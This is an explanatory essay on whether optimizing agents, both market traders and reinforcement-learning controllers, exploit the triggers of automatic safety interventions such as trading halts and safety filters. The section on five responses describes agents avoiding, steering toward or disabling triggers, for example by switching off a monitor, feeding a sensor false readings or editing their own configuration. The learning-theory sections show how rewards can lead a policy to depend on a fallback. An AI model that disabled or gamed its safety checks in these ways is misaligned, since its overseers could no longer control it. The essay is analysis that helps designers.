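# Can optimizing agents exploit the triggers of automatic safety interventions?

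## What a safety trigger is and how an agent can respond to one

An automatic safety intervention is a rule that stops, overrides or replaces an agent's actions without a human decision at that moment. Stock exchanges use such rules to pause trading when prices fall sharply, and engineers build them into aircraft, spacecraft and robots. Each rule has a trigger, which is the measured condition that starts the intervention, usually a quantity crossing a threshold. The agents under the rule, whether human traders or software steering a machine, pursue their own goals and can often tell how close the threshold is. A trigger may therefore change their behaviour before it fires, and not necessarily in the way its designer intended.

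### A falling index and a spacecraft moving too fast

On 9 March 2020, trading on the New York Stock Exchange stopped automatically six minutes after opening because the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had fallen 7%. It resumed about 15 minutes later, according to Texas Public Radio's *How Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work* (2020). NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) sets out the rule, which compares the index with its close on the previous day. A fall of 7% or 13% between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. halts trading for at least 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time ends the trading day. The 7% and 13% thresholds can each halt trading only once a day, so if the index keeps falling after a 7% halt, there is no further market-wide pause until it is down 13%. Anyone who knows the previous close can calculate the exact index level at which trading will stop.

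The spacecraft case comes from a simulation. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, model a "deputy" spacecraft that approaches a passive "chief". A primary controller, built for performance, proposes a thrust at each moment. The deputy must obey a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 m/s + 0.0041 × distance in metres

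The limit is about 4.3 metres per second at one kilometre, 0.6 at 100 metres and 0.24 at 10 metres. In one version of the system, a monitor predicts where the proposed thrust would leave the spacecraft one time step later. If the spacecraft would then break the limit, a fallback controller acts instead. This is a simpler, trusted controller that is usually worse at the task. For emergencies, Dunlap and colleagues also describe elliptical "parking orbits" around the chief that the deputy can hold indefinitely without burning fuel.

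The docking override is a safety filter, a mechanism that checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones. Engineers also call such a mechanism a shield or runtime assurance. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits a typical filter into a monitor that computes a safety margin, a fallback that supplies a safe action, and an intervention rule that decides which action goes through. In most existing filters, the agent's action passes unchanged if the margin is above a minimum, and otherwise the fallback's action replaces it. Some filters instead make the smallest correction that renders the proposed action safe, and these may not need a separate fallback controller.

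A filter has to act while damage can still be prevented. A car one metre from a wall at motorway speed has not hit anything yet, but no steering or braking can prevent the crash. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter by the largest set of states from which the system can stay safe for all time. The perfect filter changes an action if and only if that action could take the system out of this set. Real filters approximate the set, and many of the problems in later sections arise from the gap between the threshold and the true hazard.

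Interventions also differ in how long they last. Dunlap and colleagues distinguish filters that can hand control back at the next time step from "latched" filters, which keep control until a specified condition is met. The New York halt latches for at least 15 minutes. This duration affects incentives, because a trader who meets the threshold loses access to the market for a while, whereas a docking controller may lose only a single action.

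### Reinforcement learning in brief

Unlike a trader, who already has an objective, a learned controller gets its objective from training, often by reinforcement learning, a class of methods for learning to make sequences of decisions. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) sets up docking this way. The state is six numbers giving the deputy's position and velocity in three dimensions, and the action is the thrust in each direction. The agent earns 1 point for docking, loses 1 point for crashing or drifting more than 200 metres away, and collects small rewards for closing the distance. One attempt from start to finish is called an episode.

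The rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the total reward from a given step onward, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number between 0 and 1. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting thus favours reaching rewards sooner. If a behaviour near a trigger has led to higher returns, training makes it more likely, even if the agent has no notion of what the safety rule is for.

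During training the policy is still changing and makes many mistakes, so engineers prefer to train it in simulation or behind a filter. Deployment is the use of the finished policy on the real task. A designer can run the filter in training, in deployment or in both. Oh and colleagues treat a filter that runs during training as part of the environment. The agent proposes an action, the filter may execute a different one, and the agent receives the reward for the action executed. The agent can therefore propose a reckless action and still be rewarded for the safer one that the filter substituted.

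### How market interventions differ

In finance, some writers use "circuit breaker" only for a halt like the one in New York, while others use it for any mechanism that halts or constrains trading after a large price move. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) and *Calibration of circuit breakers and publication of trading halts under MiFID II* (2017), from the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, both use the broader sense. Three devices need separate names because traders can do different things under each.

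| Device | What sets it off | What traders can still do | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halt | A large price move, in one security or a whole index | Enter or cancel some kinds of order, but not trade | After a set time, often with an auction |
| Price limit | A price at the edge of the day's permitted range | Trade at any price within the range | With a new range for the next session |
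| Volatility interruption | A possible trade in one security outside a range around a reference price | Usually, submit orders to an auction | After a few minutes, usually at the auction price |

A price limit can leave sellers unable to sell, even though it looks milder than a halt because trading never formally stops. When Sifat and Mohamad compiled their survey, Shanghai's main shares could move at most 10% either way from the previous session's price. If a share falls to its lower limit and everyone expects it to be worth less, buyers have no reason to pay the limit price.

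Volatility interruptions have spread in Europe. FX News Group's *Cboe Europe Equities to launch volatility auctions and Multi-day Orders* reports that Cboe Europe, an exchange operator, planned to introduce auctions triggered by price movements for part of its market from 29 September 2025. The US rule for single stocks combines a price limit with a short halt. A stock may not trade outside a band around its average price over the preceding five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not move back within 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The US investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* gives a band of 5% for some of the most widely held stocks and wider bands for others.

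A trigger depends on its reference price as well as its percentage. A static reference, such as yesterday's close, stays fixed for hours, while a dynamic one, such as the last trade or a recent average, moves with the market. A slow decline can avoid a dynamic trigger all day and still set off a static one. In a 2025 report on new technical standards, ESMA kept the requirement that trading venues use both kinds unless they can show their national regulator that one is enough. Its earlier guidelines also let venues randomise the length of a halt within announced bounds, which makes the cost of being caught in one harder to calculate.

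### Five responses, and how to tell them apart

The designer hopes that the agent will respond to the trigger by becoming safer. A docking policy, for example, would learn to brake early enough that the override was no longer needed. Fewer interventions alone are weak evidence of this. A convincing case also needs a measure of danger that does not depend on the trigger, such as collisions or near misses, to stay low when the intervention is switched off. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robot policies train and deploy with the same filter and learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. That is useful if the filter will always be there, but a fall in overrides under these conditions does not show whether a policy has become safe by itself or has learned to work with the filter.

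The switched-off test is meant to catch reliance on the fallback, where the agent performs well because something else prevents its mistakes. Hamilton and colleagues evaluate each finished policy with and without the filter, and count it as dependent if return and success drop significantly when the filter is removed. They found that policies sometimes do become dependent. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports a more severe case, in which a standard learning algorithm trained behind a collision filter collided in 98% of episodes without it. Monitoring collisions with the filter running would not have revealed the problem. The intervention rate is a poor substitute for the test, since a policy may need only one rescue per episode and crash without it.

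An agent steers toward a trigger if the trigger's presence makes it reach the threshold more often than it otherwise would. Counting interventions cannot establish this, because a market may fall 7% on terrible news, and a policy may keep hitting its filter because it never learned to avoid it. Oh and colleagues cite control studies in which a policy that had no information about its filter kept proposing unsafe actions, so the system "chattered" between policy and override even though the policy was not steering toward the trigger. Showing that an agent does so requires comparing it with the same agent, in the same conditions, with no trigger or a different threshold. If a rush of selling that used to begin near a 5% fall begins near 8% after the threshold moves by three points, the threshold is causing it. Researchers can run this comparison in a laboratory, but exchanges almost never can,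 and Sifat and Mohamad identify the missing counterfactual as a weakness of most market studies.

An agent may also keep the measured quantity on the safe side of the threshold without reducing the hazard it stands for. This could happen with the docking rule. Dunlap and colleagues model both spacecraft as points, so their speed limit doesn't cover rotation, and a deputy that drifted in slowly while tumbling would never trigger it. In a 1997 market model by the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, which Sifat and Mohamad summarise, informed traders who expect a halt temporarily withdraw their orders to avoid causing it. The halt may not come, but the market is left with fewer orders to absorb the next large sale. An observer would see fewer interventions while an independent measure of the hazard, such as the depth of the order book or the rate of spin, stayed flat or worsened.

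Disabling the trigger means preventing the intervention from occurring even though its condition has been met. An agent might switch off the monitor, change the threshold or feed the sensor a false reading. Evidence of disabling would be an independent record showing that the quantity passed the threshold and no intervention followed, together with some trace connecting the failure to the agent's own action, because monitors also break by themselves. A false reading is easy to confuse with avoidance because the official log shows no threshold crossing in either case. Checking the sensor against a second instrument distinguishes the two, since an avoiding agent leaves the sensor accurate. Whether an agent can disable the trigger depends on what the agent's actions can affect. The docking policy outputs only three thrusts, so it has no action that reaches the filter's code, but a program with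 permission to edit its own configuration files might be able to disable its trigger.

### Planning, learning and anticipation

An observer can't tell from any of these responses alone why it occurred. People tend to imagine deliberate planning, in which an agent knows the rule, predicts how the intervention would affect it, and acts to cause or prevent the intervention. For example, a trader who would profit from a trading halt might sell heavily to set one off. An agent can plan this way as soon as it learns that the rule exists, even if it has never encountered the trigger.

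Learning from repeated reward can produce the same behaviour without any such forecast. Hamilton and colleagues guarded against this in a task where agents had to keep a simulated pendulum within one radian of upright, and leaving that range ended the episode. They added 5 points to the reward at every step to make most rewards positive, because they reasoned that an agent facing mostly negative rewards might learn to end the episode as fast as possible. If an agent loses a point at every step, it scores higher in an episode that stops after 10 steps than in one that lasts 200. The change was a precaution, and they did not report an agent that had done this, but it shows how an agent could learn to trigger a stopping rule through trial and error alone. An agent can come to rely on a safety filter in a similar way. Cao and colleagues point out that when a filter replaces many different unsafe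 proposals with one safe action, they all lead to the same result, so the agent gets little information about which proposals to give up. Behaviour learned in these ways should appear gradually over many episodes and persist for a time after the designer changes the rule.

The remaining cause requires many actors, each anticipating the others. It underlies the magnet effect, the hypothesis that when prices get close to a trigger, its existence makes them more likely to reach it. Suppose the index is down 6% and a fund manager plans to sell some shares in an hour. A halt at 7% would lock the fund in, perhaps while the news got worse, so the manager sells now. The sale pushes the price slightly lower. Other holders see the price nearing the threshold and expect more people to hurry, which gives them more reason to sell early too. Would-be buyers may cancel their orders because they also fear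 being locked in. Sifat and Mohamad trace the formal version to a 1994 model, also by Subrahmanyam, in which a rule-based halt gives uninformed traders an incentive to bring their trades forward together.

In this account, every seller would prefer the market to stay open and is trying to escape the halt, but their combined sales trigger it. Each trader plans their own sale, but none of them aims to reach the threshold. A regulator who searched the trading records for a culprit might find only frightened people acting sensibly. Under the opposite hypothesis, the holding-back effect, traders also dislike halts, but they trade less aggressively near the threshold to avoid triggering one. The same dislike can therefore push prices toward the threshold or keep them away from it, depending on whether a trader does better to hurry or to wait as it approaches.

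## Market theory: why a halt might attract prices or hold them back

Whether hurrying pays comes down to a small calculation. Suppose a trader must sell some shares before the close. Selling at once costs 0.5%, because a hurried order pushes the price down. Waiting costs nothing if the market stays open, but if a halt comes first, the trader has to keep the shares while the news gets worse, and loses 5%. If p is the chance of a halt, waiting costs 5% × p on average, which is more than 0.5% once p passes 10%. In general, the trader should sell now when

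p > (cost of selling now) / (loss if a halt comes first)

If there are three more traders, who would lose 4.5%, 4% and 3.5% in a halt, their break-even chances are about 11.1%, 12.5% and 14.3%. Bad news raises the chance of a halt to 10.5%, and each sale lowers the price enough to add another two percentage points. The first trader sells, raising the chance to 12.5%. The second then sells, raising it to 14.5%, which is enough for the third and fourth to sell too. The chance of a halt ends at 18.5%, although the news alone gave only the first trader a reason to sell.

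If each sale adds only half a point, the chance of a halt rises to 11% after the first sale and the second trader doesn't sell. The cascade therefore depends on whether one sale raises the chance enough to reach the next trader's break-even point. When there are many willing buyers, a sale barely moves the price and the cascade dies out. It also slows if selling becomes more expensive as more traders sell. If selling cost 1% instead of 0.5%, the first trader would wait until the chance of a halt reached 20%. A less harmful halt has the same effect. If a halt would cost that trader only 1%, selling early at a cost of 0.5% makes sense only when a halt is more likely than not.

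### Trades brought forward

According to Sifat and Mohamad, the idea goes back to Miller's 1989 conjecture that traders who suspect they will be unable to close a position will rush to trade in the direction of the barrier. Subrahmanyam (1994) developed the first full model in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. The model centers on traders who must buy or sell a given amount for reasons unrelated to the price, such as a pension fund that has to raise cash for this month's payments. These traders can choose when to trade but cannot skip the trade.

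Traders who move their orders forward to beat a halt trade when fewer people are ready to take the other side, so the same volume of orders moves the price further. This timing is worse for the traders themselves, and it makes prices more variable, which the halt was supposed to prevent. Subrahmanyam later suggested making halts partly random to weaken the incentive to hurry.

A second result in the same paper concerns a halt that stops trading in two linked markets at once, a large liquid one and a smaller "satellite". Some traders switch from the large market to the small one, and price variability and liquidity then fall in the large market and rise in the small one. A regulator who watched only the large market would see calmer prices and might credit the halt, when some of the trading had moved to the satellite.

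People can also rush to sell in a market that has no halt at all. Bernardo and Welch (2002), in *Financial Market Runs*, model investors who may have to sell tomorrow, for instance to repay a loan, and who know that professional dealers pay less and less as they accumulate shares. An investor sells today if

p₀ ≥ s·p₁ + (1 − s)·μ

Here p₀ is today's price, s the chance of a forced sale tomorrow, p₁ the price in that sale, and μ the value of the share to someone who can keep it. Both prices depend on how many other investors sell today.

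Suppose a share is worth 100 and the dealers' price falls evenly from 100 for the first share they take to 90 for the last. If everyone sells today, each seller gets the average, 95. Anyone who holds out and then has to sell gets 90. If forced sales would hit all investors together, the condition implies that a 20% chance of a forced sale leads investors to sell a quarter of all shares today. A 33% chance leads them to sell half, and a 50% chance leads them to sell everything. All of these sales happen before anyone needs the money. Bernardo and Welch stress that fear of a future need alone causes the selling, and that a small change in the likelihood of that need can have a large effect on the price.

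Sales can accelerate in a falling market with or without a trigger, so acceleration alone doesn't show a magnet effect. A halt can only add to the reasons for selling early, and the way the market reopens may add another. The run in this model needs sellers who don't know their place in the queue. If dealers fill orders strictly in sequence, the last sellers know that they are last and do better by waiting. The sellers just ahead of them then have the same reason to wait, and so on up the queue, until there is no run. Many markets reopen after a halt with an auction that gives every order the same price, which removes this protection.

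Bernardo and Welch argue that runs end when investors who no longer fear a forced sale notice that shares are cheap and start buying. In the four-trader example, these buyers would reduce the effect of each sale until the next trader no longer had a reason to sell too.

### A magnet effect without panic or manipulation

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives a magnet effect from investors who act rationally on their beliefs and take the price as given. An earlier draft with the same title (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) gives the workings and a numerical example.

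Two investors, each representing a large group, trade one stock over a single day. The stock pays a dividend at the close. Until then, both can see its fundamental value, which is the current level of that dividend and moves at random. One investor judges its growth correctly, while the other expects two percentage points less growth over the day. Each knows the other's view but keeps their own. The first investor, an optimist only by comparison, starts the day with 90% of all wealth. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy more shares than their own money would cover. The pessimist sells short, selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.

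Without a halt, the price S is an average of what the stock would be worth in a market of optimists alone (S_O) and in a market of pessimists alone (S_P), weighted by their shares of wealth, w_O and w_P:

S = 1 / (w_O/S_O + w_P/S_P)

If the two valuations are 100 and 98 and the optimist has 90% of the wealth, the price is about 99.8, so the pessimist has little effect on it.

The rule stops trading for the rest of the day if the price falls to (1 − α) times its starting value. In the example, α is 0.05, so a stock that opens at 100 stops trading at 95. This resembles the 20% stage of the New York rule more than the shorter pauses at the earlier stages.

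While the market is open, an investor with debts can sell shares as the price falls and repay in time. During a halt, the investor can't sell. In the model, the fundamental value could fall by any amount before the close, however unlikely a huge fall may be. The investors have logarithmic utility, a standard way to describe risk aversion in which losing everything is infinitely bad. The optimist therefore refuses to enter a halt with any debt, and the pessimist, who would face ruin if the price soared, refuses to stay short.

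The optimist now wants fewer shares, and only the pessimist can buy what the optimist sells. Someone must hold every share, so the price must fall until the pessimist is willing to put their entire wealth into the stock. The price at closure therefore equals the pessimist's valuation, even though the pessimist may own only a small part of the market's wealth.

Both investors foresee this, so it affects the price well before the threshold. Without a halt, the optimist would borrow and buy more as the price fell, but with one, the optimist eventually starts to sell as the threshold approaches. Chen and colleagues call this "self-predatory" trading, because optimists as a group are hurt by their own selling. A quarter of the way through the day, the price can be up to 1.2% lower than it would be without a halt at the same fundamental value. Three quarters of the way through, the difference is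 at most 0.3%, because little time remains for the disagreement about growth to matter.

The discount is only about 1%, but it opens up over a narrow range, so the price falls faster than fundamental value. Early in the day, volatility at the threshold reaches 6% a day, against about 3% without the halt, so a 1% fall in fundamental value lowers the price by roughly 2%. The amplification is strongest when the pessimist has little wealth, because the optimist then sets the price almost alone and it has further to fall when the pessimist takes over.

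### Where the pull is strongest

A more volatile price covers a given distance sooner, and this is why the chance of reaching the threshold goes up. A rough calculation gives the sizes involved. For a price that moves at random with no trend and constant volatility σ, the chance of falling a distance d within time h is approximately

P = 2Φ(−d / (σ√h))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a price 1% above the threshold and a window of 30 minutes in a trading day of six and a half hours. With daily volatility of 3%, the chance of reaching the threshold is about 23%. With 6% it is about 55%. Move the price to within 0.1% of the threshold and the two figures become 90% and 95%. The halt now makes little difference, because almost any price that close will touch the threshold within half an hour.

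In the full model, volatility changes as the price moves, but the pattern is the same. Chen and colleagues compare the probability of reaching the threshold within 10, 30 and 90 minutes with and without the halt. The difference is negligible when the price is far from the threshold. It grows as the price falls, then shrinks to zero because both probabilities approach one at the threshold. For shorter windows, the difference peaks closer to the threshold. A study of only the last few price changes before a halt could therefore miss a magnet effect that occurred earlier.

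Whether a halt appears to reduce volatility also depends on how volatility is measured. In the same example, trading stops after a 5% fall. As one would expect, this makes gaps of more than 6.5% between the day's highest and lowest price less likely. But it makes gaps between 4.5% and 6.5% more likely, and it raises the chance of a day with very high moment-to-moment volatility.

Data from a market without halts will make a tight threshold look safer than it is. The data show how often prices fell 5% without the rule, but such falls become more frequent once the rule exists, and the difference grows as the threshold gets tighter.

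The published version also predicts that trading activity jumps near the threshold and that returns become more negatively skewed, meaning that large moves are increasingly likely to be downward. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, from the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes how the researchers tested the model on trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market moved closer to the nearest halt, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading volume rose, and skewness became more negative.

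The model predicts this pattern, and because the test uses every time prices approached the threshold, it does not depend on the few days when a halt occurred. But falling markets tend to become more volatile anyway, and the run described by Bernardo and Welch would also produce heavier selling. The pattern is therefore evidence that the model is consistent with real trading, but weaker evidence that the threshold caused the change.

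The theoretical result also depends on the optimist giving up all borrowing at the closure, which follows from allowing the fundamental value to fall by any amount in any length of time. Chen and colleagues tried a version in which the value moves in 500 small steps and cannot end the day below about half its starting level, so the optimist can safely keep some debt. When the optimist starts with 30% or 60% of the wealth, the halt still lowers the price and raises volatility. At 90%, the figure in the main example, the halt instead raises the price and reduces volatility. An optimist this rich can hold the entire market with only a little borrowing, while the closure limits how much the pessimist can sell short, so the optimist sets the price.

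That reversal deserves more weight than a robustness check usually gets. Lenders and borrowers plan around losses they consider possible, and no one expects a broad stock index to lose half its value during a 15-minute pause. The direction of the effect can depend on how much investors cut their borrowing before a real halt, which is an empirical question.

### The argument for stopping trading

In the model of Chen and colleagues, everyone always knows the price at which an order will go through. Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, start from the observation that traders don't always know this. A trader who places a market order to sell accepts whatever price is available and learns it afterwards. A trader who places a limit order names a price in advance, without knowing what information the market will have when the order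 goes through. Neither order lets the trader use everything that will be known at the moment of the trade. This hardly matters on an ordinary day, but during the crash of October 1987, trades made minutes apart went through at very different prices.

Greenwald and Stein call this uncertainty transactional risk. It rises sharply when a very large volume of orders reaches the market, and it deters buyers who think shares have become cheap, the people most able to stop a crash. Such a buyer might pay 90 for a share worth 100, but stays away if an order sent at 90 might go through at 97 or only after the news has changed. Without those buyers, each further sale pushes the price down more. *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, a review by the economist Lucy Ackert for the British Government Office for Science, quotes Greenwald and Stein's view that a halt should reduce this risk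 "in an effort to stimulate value-buyer responsiveness".

A pause can hold back a price fall by letting orders collect before anyone trades. According to Liberty Street Economics, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York blog, halts give hesitant investors information about order imbalances, or how far sell orders outnumber buy orders. Critics argue that if prices are falling because companies are worth less, the pause only postpones the fall.

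Greenwald and Stein mainly address what happens once a market is in trouble, while Subrahmanyam addresses what traders do beforehand. Both arguments can be right, and they interact because the loss a trader expects from a halt depends on what the trader thinks the halt will do. If sellers believe that it will bring back buyers and that trading will resume at a fair price, the 5% loss in the opening example might become 1%, and the break-even chance would rise from 10% to 50%. The magnet effect would therefore be weaker if traders trust the halt to work well, and stronger if they expect a worse price at the reopening.

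Ackert describes two other models in which price limits are beneficial for different reasons. In Kodres and O'Brien's model, limits help investors share risk when a shock arrives before they can complete their trades. In Westerhoff's, limits keep prices closer to their true value if investors tend to chase trends. However, Sifat and Mohamad report Fong's 1996 argument that well-informed traders may watch prices less closely if they know that a halt will alert them to trouble. With fewer of these traders in the market between halts, random trades would move prices more, so reliance on the safety mechanism would do harm even while the mechanism is idle.

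### When traders wait instead

The traders in the opening example are too small to cause a halt by themselves, and the prospect of one gives them a reason to sell quickly. A large fund whose own sales could trigger the halt can have a reason to slow down. For example, the fund might have ten blocks of shares to sell, each of which would lower the price by 0.1%, when the price is 0.5% above the threshold. If it sells steadily, its fifth block triggers the halt and it is left holding the other five. It may do better to sell three or four blocks and wait for buyers to return.

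In Subrahmanyam's 1997 model, informed traders scale back to avoid causing a halt because they take their own effect on the price into account. The investors in Chen and colleagues' model do not, so that model cannot produce deliberate restraint. Whether restraint outweighs the rush to trade before a halt in a real market would depend partly on who holds the shares. Traders should hold back more in a market dominated by a few large institutions than in one with millions of small investors, unless the institutions fear one another. Ackert points out that small investors pay more to trade when informed traders withdraw.

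The prospect of a closure can also calm prices when individual investors have no influence over them. Chen and colleagues examine a case in which one investor becomes more optimistic after good news and more pessimistic after bad news. Far above the threshold, this investor is eager to buy, but the threat of a later closure makes them less aggressive, so volatility is lower than it would be without the halt. Near the threshold, volatility is higher than it would be without the halt. In this model, the lower threshold attracts prices, but adding an upper threshold that also closes the market holds them back, because the pessimist sets the price there too. This slows the price's rise toward the upper limit and reduces volatility.

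A third line of work asks when a halt can stop a run that would have happened anyway. Draus and Van Achter (2012), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Runs*, build on the reasoning of Bernardo and Welch. Investors can sell early or late, and a shock may force them to sell late. Some would like to go early, without needing the money, to get ahead of the others. A halt stops trading in either round if too many sell orders push the price past a limit. What happens depends on how tight the limit is and on how much investors stand to lose from a shock:

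| Limit and expected loss | What investors do |
|---|---|
| Very loose limit | They run as if there were no halt |
| Limit tight relative to the price impact of selling, small expected loss | More of them may sell early, because they expect the halt to block them if a shock comes |
| Intermediate limit, large expected loss | Early selling would set off the halt, so trading moves to the late round, when only those who need to sell do so |
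| Very tight limit, large expected loss | The halt stops trading in both rounds |

The second row is close to Subrahmanyam's effect. In the third, the halt works as its supporters hope, but because it stops investors who still want to sell early, not because traders choose to be careful near a threshold. An observer who saw little early trading could not tell from the volume alone whether investors had held back or the halt had stopped them.

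Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, extend the model and identify another way a tight halt can backfire. Selling early is risky for an investor who may turn out not to need the cash, because the price might already have dropped a long way as others sold. A tight limit caps that drop, so it encourages early selling by lowering the cost of selling now, whereas in Subrahmanyam's mechanism the halt raises the cost of waiting. The problem arises when the chance of a future shock is small but not zero. If that chance is moderately high, many investors would sell early for no good reason, and a tight limit is best because it stops them. If investors probably need cash already, a loose limit is best because it lets them sell to get it.

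*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) also models the expectation of a halt as feeding back into the price, and proposes a trigger based on volatility.

### Who gains and who loses

A magnet effect makes halts more frequent, but investors would not necessarily be better off without them. In their 2017 draft, Chen and colleagues treated a halt as simply a loss of welfare, because investors who want to pass risk to someone more willing to bear it cannot do so while the market is closed. In the published paper, they find that halts can lower or raise overall welfare, depending on whether people trade mainly to share risk or mainly to speculate on mistaken beliefs.

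The second possibility arises because people with wrong beliefs lose money by trading on them, and a closed market stops that trading. In the draft's example, the investor with correct beliefs ends the day with 90.43% of all wealth on average without a halt and 90.36% with one. The mistaken investor keeps the difference. The halt also eliminates extreme losses for the better-informed investor, but it makes a loss of more than a tenth of their starting share of the wealth considerably more likely, because it freezes everyone's position after a bad fall.

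Bongaerts and colleagues draw a similar distinction from their own model. A halt does good when it blocks wasteful early selling by people who turn out not to need the money, but does harm when it blocks useful selling by people who need cash now. The regulator setting the threshold sees only a falling price and many sell orders, and may be unable to tell which kind of selling produced them.

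## Learning theory: when a reward-maximizing agent responds to an intervention

A trader near a threshold compares the cost of selling now with the expected loss from a halt. A reinforcement learning agent can arrive at a similar comparison through training, because an intervention changes the average reward for each action. An intervention that raises the reward for a dangerous action gives the agent a reason to take that action more often, while one that lowers the reward for a useful action gives it a reason to give up the action or find a way around the intervention.

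### How a fallback can make a dangerous route pay

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes. The careful route always returns 7. The fast route returns 10 when it goes well, but 40% of the time it ends in a crash worth −20, so its average is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

A well-trained robot takes the careful route and never crashes. An engineer then adds a fallback controller that takes over just before a crash, so the robot delivers late for a reward of 9 instead of crashing. This raises the fast route's average reward to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6, so the robot switches from the careful route to the fast one and triggers the fallback on 40% of its trips.

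The robot gets a reward of 10 for a fast trip that needs no rescue and 9 for one that does, so it does best when the trigger doesn't fire, much as the sellers would rather the market stayed open. The fallback only reduces the reward the robot stands to lose by risking a fast trip.

If the figure of 9 accounts for every downside of a rescue, this isn't a problem, because the robot has found a better way to work. But the figure may leave out wear on the brakes, the fright to a pedestrian, or the chance that someone later removes the fallback. Without the fallback, the same policy would average −2 and crash on 40% of its trips. Engineers test for this kind of dependence by switching a filter off.

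The engineer could charge the robot a penalty c for each intervention. The fast route then averages 9.6 − 0.4c, which falls below 7 only if c is above 6.5. A penalty of 5 looks severe next to a return of 9, but it leaves the fast route at 7.6, and the robot triggers the fallback exactly as often as it did with no penalty. In general, the penalty has to exceed

(average of the fast route − return of the careful route) / (chance of an intervention)

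Rarer interventions therefore need larger penalties. If only 10% of fast trips needed a rescue, the fast route would average 9.9, and the penalty would have to be above 29.

Real fallbacks sometimes fail. If this one works with probability q, and the robot crashes when it doesn't, the fast route averages

6 + 0.4 × [9q − 20(1 − q)] = 11.6q − 2

This beats the careful route once q exceeds about 0.78.

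| Chance that the fallback works | Average of the fast route | Robot's choice | Trips that end in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2 | Careful | 0% |
| 75% | 6.7 | Careful | 0% |
| 80% | 7.28 | Fast | 8% |
| 90% | 8.44 | Fast | 4% |
| 99% | 9.48 | Fast | 0.4% |
| 100% | 9.6 | Fast | 0% |

Raising the fallback's success rate from 75% to 80% increases the robot's crash rate from zero to 8% of trips. Further improvements lower the crash rate, but it returns to zero only when the fallback never fails. An engineer who tested only the fallback would see it improve steadily throughout.

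When the fallback is 80% reliable, switching to the fast route raises the robot's expected reward slightly, from 7 to 7.28. The switch is a loss only if a crash is really worse than the −20 assigned by the reward. If a crash is really worth −100, the fast route is worth only 0.88 at that point. If the engineer had put −100 into the reward, the robot would have kept to the careful route until the fallback was about 94% reliable. The robot exploits the fallback to the extent that its reward understates the harm of a crash.

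The penalty needed to keep the robot on the careful route also rises with the fallback's reliability, from 0.7 at 80% to 3.6 at 90% and 6.5 at 100%. A penalty of 3 that works at 80% reliability could therefore stop working after an upgrade to 90%.

### What the learner can see

With only two routes, the robot can learn both averages by trying each route many times. Most robot controllers choose from a continuous range, such as a range of speeds or thrusts, and a filter can then hide the information the robot needs to learn caution. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. If the highest safe speed at a bend is 50 km/h, proposals of 60 and 90 both become 50 and earn the same reward, so the learner has no reason to prefer 60 to 90.

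Cao and colleagues' point about lost information applies here, and Markgraf and colleagues make it precise. Many algorithms improve a policy by estimating the value of each action and shifting the policy slightly in the direction that increases this value. Beyond the safe limit, a correct estimate is flat, so nothing moves the policy back. In Markgraf and colleagues' simplified quadrotor example, the policy settled on an unsafe action, which the filter corrected to a safe action that was not the best one. A less accurate estimate can help, because its errors may leave a slope for the policy to follow.

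If the filter is part of the policy, the learner can calculate how each correction depends on its proposal, but the difficulty remains. A small change to an unsafe proposal may leave the corrected action unchanged, in which case the learner can't tell from the calculation how to improve. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best attainable return is the same whether designers treat the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy.

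A fixed penalty for each intervention only partly solves this, since 60 and 90 still cost the same as each other. A common alternative grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w × (proposed action − executed action)²

With a weight w of 0.01, proposing 60 costs 1 and proposing 90 costs 16, so each small step toward 50 pays.

Here any positive weight gives the agent a reason to propose 50, because it then earns the same reward without the penalty. The delivery robot needed a penalty above 6.5 because it could not perform the rescue itself, so avoiding interventions meant giving up the fast route. If it could brake at the dangerous moment as well as the fallback does, even a tiny penalty would make it better to brake unaided, because it would keep the 9.6 without needing the fallback. How large the penalty must be therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can learn to do what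 the fallback does.

### When an agent does better by being stopped

Some interventions end the episode. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step and has 50 steps left. Carrying on costs 50, so without discounting the agent does better to trigger any termination that costs less than 50. If each step costs c, there are n steps left, and stopping costs K, the agent should stop when

K < c × n

A crash penalty of 20 would deter this agent only once 20 or fewer steps remained, so the incentive to crash is strongest at the start of the episode. The incentive is weaker if the trigger is hard to reach, because an agent that needs 10 steps to get there avoids losing only the remaining 40 points. Discounting also weakens it. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing 1 point per step for 50 steps is equivalent to losing about 39.5 points at the start, so a penalty of 45 would deter the agent, though it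 wouldn't without discounting.

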